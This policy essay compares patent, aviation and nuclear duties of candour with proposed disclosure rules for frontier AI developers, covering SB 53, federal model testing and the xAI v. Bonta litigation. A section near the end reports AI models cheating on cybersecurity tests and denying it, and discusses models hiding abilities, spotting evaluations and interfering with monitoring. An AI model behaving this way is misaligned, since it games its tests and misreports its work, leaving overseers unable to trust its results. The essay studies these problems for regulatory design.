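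The study is good evidence that courts did not choose patents at random, but weaker evidence that they chose correctly. Failing to disclose a document is the most common accusation, and a patent that lists few documents is easier to challenge on that ground whether or not anyone lied. The study also did not measure whether the duty improved examiners' decisions. Wasserman's *Limiting the Inequitable Conduct Defense* says that the Federal Circuit's expansion of the doctrine before 2011 did not appear to have improved patent quality.

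The economist Ryan Lampe calculated that applicants withheld 21% to 33% of relevant citations. According to PoliSciData, a website that summarises research, Kuhn, Younge and Marco re-examined the question in 2023 and found no evidence of withholding. Withholding is difficult to measure because applicants need not list documents the examiner already has, so a missing citation may be proper. If applicants do hide very few publications, the duty may be deterring them, or they may see little point in hiding something an examiner can find.

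Court statistics cannot separate these explanations either. Suppose 1,000 applicants each know a damaging fact, and 100 of them would hide it if the law allowed. If the duty deterred 80 of those, 20 would still hide the fact, and the courts might discover one. Now suppose only 20 applicants would hide it if the law allowed, and the duty deterred none of them. The courts might again discover one, so the number of findings could be the same whether the duty prevented 80 concealments or none.

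### How Europe manages without a general duty

The American approach is unusual even within American law. Duffy (2013) observed in *The Inequities of Inequitable Conduct* that courts in other fields do not use their inherent powers to regulate how agencies conduct their proceedings. The European Patent Office has no general duty of candour. Applicants must provide the search results from an earlier application whose filing date they rely on, and the Office can ask what other prior art they know of. Otherwise, its examiners depend on their own searches. Anyone can oppose a patent within nine months of its grant.

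European competition law punishes some companies that mislead patent offices. In 1993 the company that is now AstraZeneca applied in several countries for certificates to extend protection for its ulcer drug Losec beyond the life of the patent. In Germany and Denmark, a medicine qualified only if its first marketing authorisation in the European Community came after 1 January 1988. The company gave the date as March 1988, although France and Luxembourg had both authorised Losec in 1987. It had used the date when a price list was published in Luxembourg, and it did not tell the patent offices that it had done so.

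After two makers of generic drugs complained in 1999, the European Commission fined AstraZeneca €60 million in 2005 for these statements and for a separate scheme to hinder competitors. In *AstraZeneca v. Commission*, the General Court upheld most of the decision in 2010 but cut the fine to €52.5 million because the Commission had not fully proved the effects of the separate scheme. The Court of Justice dismissed the company's appeal in 2012.

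AstraZeneca argued that the regulation was unclear and that a medicine is not really authorised until a company can sell it at an approved price. The courts answered that it could have made this argument openly, by telling the offices how it had chosen the date and giving them the earlier dates. The Commission did not have to prove bad faith, although the Court of Justice accepted that an honest mistake is not automatically an abuse. This rule is stricter on intent than *Therasense*, but it applies only to companies that dominate a market, so a small firm that misled the offices in the same way would not have broken it. The case also took 13 years from complaint to final judgment.

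Europe's experience shows that a patent system can work without a general duty of candour, but not that the American duty is useless. Many companies seek patents on both sides of the Atlantic, and European examiners can read the American files, so they may benefit from documents that applicants disclosed only because American law required it. A low number of European findings of deceit would not prove that applicants there are honest, because most European courts give litigants much less power to demand each other's internal documents than American courts do, which makes deceit harder to prove. If the two systems produce patents of different quality, the opposition procedure and the way examiners search could explain the difference just as well as the duty could.

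### What the patent evidence predicts for safety filings

A duty of candour for AI developers would probably not cause as many accusations as the patent duty has if only an attorney general could enforce it. That could change if a legislature let private plaintiffs sue over safety filings. In that case, the legislature should copy the *Exergen* rule against vague accusations.

Over-disclosure is more likely. A developer would send too much if the law punished omissions heavily, defined "material" vaguely and treated a fact as disclosed wherever it appeared. Suppose a developer runs 400 evaluations before releasing a model, and three of them suggest that its safeguards fail. It could submit a 900-page report with those three on pages 212, 540 and 871, and later say truthfully that it had disclosed them. AI tools would make such a report easy to write and would help an official search it, but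 a search is less reliable than having the developer say which results worried its own staff.

Several rules could reduce this problem:

- **Ranked adverse findings.** The developer would list at the front the known results that most strongly contradict its conclusions, with the worst first. A serious result that appeared only in an appendix would count as undisclosed. The patent experience suggests that developers would resist, since any ranking gives an accuser something to attack. The law should therefore protect a developer that ranked its results in good faith, even if an official would have chosen a different order.
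- **A page limit on the summary.** A limit of perhaps ten pages would force the developer to choose, while the full results stayed in an appendix. A limit on the whole filing would be a mistake, because a developer could blame it for whatever it left out.
- **A narrow definition of "material".** The law could require disclosure of known results that contradict a specific statement in the filing. This would give developers a clearer rule than "anything an official might consider important". But long patent lists survived *Therasense*, so a narrow definition probably would not be enough without one of the other rules.

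A fee on the Patent Office's scale would achieve nothing, since a leading developer would hardly notice $800.

None of these rules helps if the developer omits the three results altogether. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which outside evaluators, protected whistleblowers and reports of harmful incidents supplement what developers publish.

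Regular checks would also make it possible to measure a duty's benefit. An auditor could choose evaluations at random from a developer's logs and work out what proportion of the adverse results were missing from its filings. If that proportion fell after the duty took effect, the duty was probably working. Illinois would have to ask its auditors for this figure separately, and should also ask for the same figure for the period before the duty began. Comparing Illinois with California would not be enough, because the same companies file in both states and will probably send them much the same documents.

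## Whether the argument from patents to AI holds

The argument for giving AI developers a duty like the one patent applicants owe rests on four premises:

1. Regulators depend on developers' reports as patent examiners depend on applicants.
2. Candour is the price of something valuable that the public grants.
3. The facts that matter exist, and people at the company know them.
4. The government may lawfully make the company disclose them.

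Patents satisfy all four conditions fairly well, but AI satisfies them less well. Most AI laws grant developers nothing, a developer can avoid learning a damaging fact by not running the test that would reveal it, and a federal appeals court is now considering how much a state can make AI companies disclose.

### What federal testers can see

Patent examiners can search earlier patents but cannot try out an invention, which was one of the C.C.P.A.'s reasons for expecting candour from applicants. The US government, however, can test AI models. By May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small unit of the Commerce Department, had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed that month to give the center early access, and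 OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated similar agreements from 2024. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported that the agreements also allow testing after release. Officials who can test a model directly seem to depend less on the developer's candour than examiners do on an applicant's.

The centre has had a difficult year, however. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has no permanent leader. One director lost the job within days of starting in April, and his successor resigned after a few months. The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that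 the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. Some observers expect the move to bring CAISSI more influence and money, while critics fear that the White House could soften its findings to suit the industry.

CAISI has also paused public reports on its model reviews. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in June that officials had told the centre to do so while they carried out a new executive order. Senator Ted Budd's press release *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026) shows that the pause worried at least one Republican. During the pause, state regulators cannot compare a developer's filing with the federal results unless someone shares those results privately.

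President Trump had signed that order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. It directs several agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. A developer whose model scores high enough may choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned of gaps if major developers decline, the criteria cover too few models, or the review is too short to find the risks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. The administration finished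 the detailed framework in August but has kept it from the public, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

Even if Congress made CAISSI a large testing centre with more money and required it to publish again, it would see mainly the finished model. It would not learn how earlier versions behaved, which experiments the developer abandoned, or what the developer's own staff had warned about. If a developer's testers spent six months attacking a model's safeguards and found one method that worked, federal testers with 30 days might miss it, although the developer could have described it in a paragraph.

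Outsiders know even less about how developers use models internally. ARI wants developers to report what share of their computing power goes to AI systems doing research autonomously, and what share of those systems' outputs a person examines. Nobody can work out either figure by testing a model. ARI also argues that regulators should inspect companies as well as models, because tests can reveal that a model has crossed a danger threshold and the developer did nothing, but only an inspection can reveal that the developer skipped an evaluation.

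Regulators depend less on the developer after a release, because anyone can then try the model and publish what they find. Users may disprove a false claim about a public chatbot within days, whereas a patent applicant's failed experiments may stay hidden for the life of the patent. The comparison with patents is therefore strongest for models that the developer has not yet released or uses only internally.

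Candour would still be necessary with more inspection. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps its own inspectors at every operating American nuclear power plant and still requires the owners to give it complete and accurate information.

### Candour without a grant

Applying for a patent is voluntary, and an inventor who dislikes the duty of candour can avoid it by keeping the invention secret. SB 53 applies to a developer that releases a model in California, even though the developer is not asking the public for anything. If candour is owed only in exchange for a public grant, the duty in patent law is no reason for California to require candour from AI developers.

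The federal government may have started granting AI developers permission to release their models. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework for reviewing models is voluntary "in name only". On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited its launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and in July the administration cleared a broad launch.

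By its own terms, the executive order authorises no mandatory licensing. Just Security argued that courts would quickly block a licensing system with no basis in statute, and the order claims no such basis. But a developer that has just seen a competitor's models leave the market may seek approval rather than wait for a court to rule. The Center for American Progress makes a good case that approval now matters in practice, though two episodes do not establish how the government will treat every release.

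If releases do depend on approval, a court applying the but-for test would have an official decision to examine. But because the criteria are secret, it could not easily tell which missing facts would have changed that decision. The secrecy also makes it hard for developers to decide what to volunteer. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted in October that the public did not know which models the framework covers. He also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two assessments are not independent.

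Congress could create an open approval system instead. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) consider how one might work, using the approval of aircraft, drugs and nuclear reactors as models. Aircraft and reactor regulators already have rules on candour that concern physical danger, as AI safety filings do.

The aviation rule followed two Boeing 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. In both, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about MCAS. The pilots learned in 2016 that the software could operate at much lower speeds than the FAA's training specialists believed, but they did not tell the specialists. The FAA then left MCAS out of its report on pilot training, and American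 airlines' manuals did not mention it. Prosecutors charged only one of the pilots, and a jury acquitted him.

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. A company seeking approval for a large aircraft must now tell the FAA about any system that can change the flight path without a command from the crew, and how that system might fail. It must also submit its own assessment of the danger and report new information that would materially alter what it submitted. A company that knowingly breaks these rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

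The NRC's rule, 10 CFR 50.9, is broader. It requires the information that a plant's owner gives the NRC, and the records the owner has to keep, to be "complete and accurate in all material respects". An owner can break this part of the rule by honest mistake, although the NRC treats deliberate falsehoods more severely. The owner must also report, within two working days, any information it has identified as having significant implications for public safety. It breaks this requirement only if it recognised the significance and did not report the information.

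Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, shows what the rule is meant to prevent. In 2001 the NRC, worried about cracks in reactor lids, wanted the plant to shut down for an inspection by the end of the year. The operator persuaded it to wait until February 2002, partly by overstating how thorough its past inspections had been. In March, workers found that leaking acid had eaten through the lid's thick steel, leaving only a thin lining to hold back the pressure. The operator paid $28 million in 2006 to settle a criminal case over its statements to the NRC. A developer that exaggerated in a system card how thoroughly it had tested its model would mislead a regulator in much the same way.

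The table compares the three duties.

| | Patents | Large aircraft | Nuclear plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company wants | An exclusive right | Approval of a design | A licence to build or run a reactor |
| What it must disclose | Known information material to the patent | Listed safety information, including failure modes | Complete and accurate answers, plus any serious safety information it has identified |
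| State of mind needed for a penalty | Specific intent to deceive | Knowledge | None for inaccurate answers |
| Does the duty continue after approval? | No | Yes | Yes |

The aviation and nuclear rules are better models for safety filings than Rule 56. They bind the company itself, so a regulator does not have to find one employee who both knew the truth and handled the filing. They also still apply after approval, which matters because a developer may learn most about a model once customers are using it. But regulators wrote them for industries with settled engineering standards. Aircraft designers have official guidance on which failures count as catastrophic, while AI developers still write many of their own definitions. Such rules also do not always prevent deception. The NRC's rule had been in force for more than ten years when the operator of Davis-Besse misled the agency.

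Both rules still depend on a company needing permission, which would leave California without a justification. American car safety law provides one. Carmakers certify that their own cars meet federal standards and need no approval before selling them, but they must report a safety defect within five working days of determining that it exists. Drivers and pedestrians cannot inspect a car's software or brakes, so the law puts the duty to report on the company that can. The same reasoning applies to AI models, whether or not the government has granted their developers anything.

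A legislature could also create a benefit for developers and make it conditional on candour. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, point to the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which capped the nuclear industry's liability for accidents. They suggest that a similar cap could persuade AI developers to accept strict documentation rules. Victims of a serious accident might then recover only part of their losses, and ARI opposes giving developers any such protection. California can require honest reports without offering a liability cap in return.

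### The developer that does not look

Patent law can limit the duty of candour to known facts because an examiner searches the prior art anyway. If an AI developer decides not to run an experiment, no official will necessarily run it instead.

A duty to disclose known facts could therefore discourage developers from looking for them. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a $2 million test would show its model can help amateurs make a dangerous virus. Reporting that result would delay the release by four weeks, at a cost of $400 million. If the developer must disclose the result, the test costs it $82 million on average ($2 million to run, plus a fifth of $400 million). Without the duty, the developer could keep a bad result to itself, so the test would cost only $2 million. Skipping the test costs nothing in either case.

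The calculation leaves out the developer's own reasons to test, such as avoiding a disaster or fixing the model before customers see the problem. These reasons are strong, and leading developers run many tests that no law requires. Negligence law gives them another reason. Kierans and colleagues describe a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. The court found that the owner had breached its duty of care, even though going without a receiver was common practice, because a receiver was cheap compared with the cargo it could have saved. A court could likewise fault a developer for skipping a cheap test that none of its competitors ran. But someone usually has to suffer harm before a negligence case begins.

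Avoiding knowledge is also a familiar problem in industries with elaborate safety rules. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which found a "strategic overlooking of 'uncomfortable knowledge'". Companies and officials followed formal procedures while serious problems persisted. An AI developer could similarly fill a system card with accurate results from easy tests.

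The law could pair the duty of candour with a duty to test. A missing test is much easier to detect than a hidden result, because an official can see that the filing contains no score. If the developer in the example were certain to be caught skipping the test, a penalty a little above $82 million would make skipping it unprofitable. The developer might still run the test and conceal the result, so a duty to test could not replace the duty of candour.

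Under ARI's proposal, each developer would explain how it evaluates five kinds of risk and why its methods are sufficient, and the government would set minimum testing standards and update them regularly. This is better than writing a permanent list of tests into a statute, because the list would soon be out of date. Developers would still have an incentive to choose narrow tests, so they should also have to follow up specific warnings, much as patent attorneys already must under *Brasseler*. If a researcher reports that a model gave alarming advice about viruses, the company should investigate even if the model has passed every required test.

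Developers who do extra testing also need some protection. ARI's protection for truthful disclosures does not cover the $400 million cost of a delay. A regulator could reduce the disincentive to test by letting a developer release the model with additional safeguards during the investigation, where that is safe. For a result as serious as the model helping with a dangerous virus, the delay may be unavoidable.

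### Honest reports of unreliable tests

A developer can run every required test, report every result and still mislead the regulator, because the model may behave differently in a test than in ordinary use. Patent examiners seldom face this difficulty, because most inventions work the same way in both settings. Curtiss's plastic-coated fibre, for example, carried the same amount of light whether or not a patent examiner was assessing it.

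Some AI test results already need careful interpretation. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, July 2026) reported that Britain's AI Security Institute had tested five models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. Cheating may raise a model's score above what its skills deserve, whereas hiding its abilities would lower the score. Because models may not admit to cheating, a developer cannot check a result simply by asking the model how it got the answer.

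Running more trials does not solve the problem. If a model never interferes with monitoring in 500 independent trials, we can be 95% confident that it would do so in less than about 0.6% of similar cases. That is weak assurance for a model that performs a million tasks a day, since 0.6% of a million is 6,000. And if the model can detect that it is being tested, the 500 trials may provide almost no evidence about what it does elsewhere.

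The duty of candour can still make developers disclose known reasons to doubt a test. If a developer's staff have seen the model write "this looks like an evaluation" in its reasoning, the developer should report that along with the score. It should also report how closely the test resembled real use, and correct the filing if customers' experience contradicts it. These duties would not make the original result reliable, but they would stop an official from trusting it more than the developer does.

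California's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith would rightly protect a developer misled by its own model, but that protection should narrow as evidence of such behaviour accumulates. A developer that knows its models cheat on tests can reasonably write that it saw no deception in 500 trials. It would be much less reasonable for it to conclude that the model does not deceive people.

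### Forcing a company to disclose

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to suppress it. Courts are fairly lenient when a law requires a business to give customers plain, uncontroversial facts about what it sells, and stricter when a law demands opinions. In two 2024 cases about demands for opinions, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that the state probably could not make online businesses assess whether their services might expose children to harmful material, or make large social media companies report whether and how they define categories such as hate speech.

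A patent applicant who does not want to disclose something can give up the application. A developer covered by SB 53 has no public grant to give up, so it can avoid its reporting duties only by leaving the frontier AI business.

The AI company xAI is challenging a different California law on similar grounds. According to Goodwin, Assembly Bill 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish high-level summaries of their training data, covering 12 categories of information. xAI sued in December 2025, arguing that the law compels speech, takes its trade secrets without compensation and is too vague to follow. On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues, according to AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta*.

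According to Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law*, Bernal accepted that training data could in theory be a trade secret, but found that xAI had not shown that its datasets or methods were uniquely sensitive compared with its competitors'. He also thought the summaries could help people decide whether to trust a model. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which heard the case on 18 November. The court had published no decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026).

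The Knight First Amendment Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) supports California, even though the institute exists to defend free speech. It argues that AI companies control what the public can learn about their systems, and that transparency laws help people make informed choices. An AI safety group and 28 scholars and civil society groups also sided with California in Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026).

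A duty to disclose bad test results would be easier to defend than the training-data law because the state has a stronger interest in preventing mass casualties than in informing customers, and because the developer could send the results to a regulator in confidence. The duty would be harder to defend if the state also demanded the developer's opinion on whether the remaining risk was acceptable. A legislature should therefore concentrate on facts, such as the number of test runs and their scores.

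xAI's complaint about vagueness is relevant to any duty that depends on the word "material". Goodwin notes that California has not explained how much detail a "high-level" summary needs. A developer could similarly object that it cannot predict what a reasonable official would consider important. Courts have applied materiality standards to patents and securities for decades, so this objection probably would not defeat the whole duty. It is another reason to define "material" narrowly.

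In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution protects trade secrets as property. The case concerned data that Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency to get pesticides approved. Monsanto had no claim over data it submitted knowing that the agency might disclose them, because it had accepted that condition in return for permission to sell its products. It could have a claim over data it submitted when the law promised confidentiality. An AI law that does not grant developers permission to sell their products cannot rely on the Court's reasoning about accepted conditions. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish cigarette makers' ingredient lists.

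Confidential filing avoids most of this difficulty, since developers can share secrets with a regulator without revealing them to competitors. But it prevents researchers, journalists and customers from noticing false statements, and it gives hackers a new target. The Congressional Research Service raised the concern about hackers in relation to the federal government's collection of sensitive model details.

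Regulators often do not need the most dangerous details. An official needs to know that a model gave working instructions for making a toxin in 14 of 200 attempts, but does not need the instructions themselves. The developer could report the figures and keep the full transcripts on its own secure systems for an inspector to examine. ARI would divide the information similarly. The public would receive summaries only on safety, evaluation and oversight, and examiners would have access to the internal records.

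The Ninth Circuit's decision in the xAI case may not settle how far states can go. The court is reviewing only Bernal's refusal to block the law temporarily, and xAI based its speech and trade-secret claims on how the law affects xAI itself. If the judges uphold his ruling because xAI offered too little evidence about its data, another developer could bring a similar challenge with better evidence. A broad ruling for xAI on compelled speech would matter much more. Simpson, in *xAI v. Bonta*, warned that the case could invalidate or weaken "all kinds of transparency laws", and the public reports that SB 53 requires would then be an obvious target.
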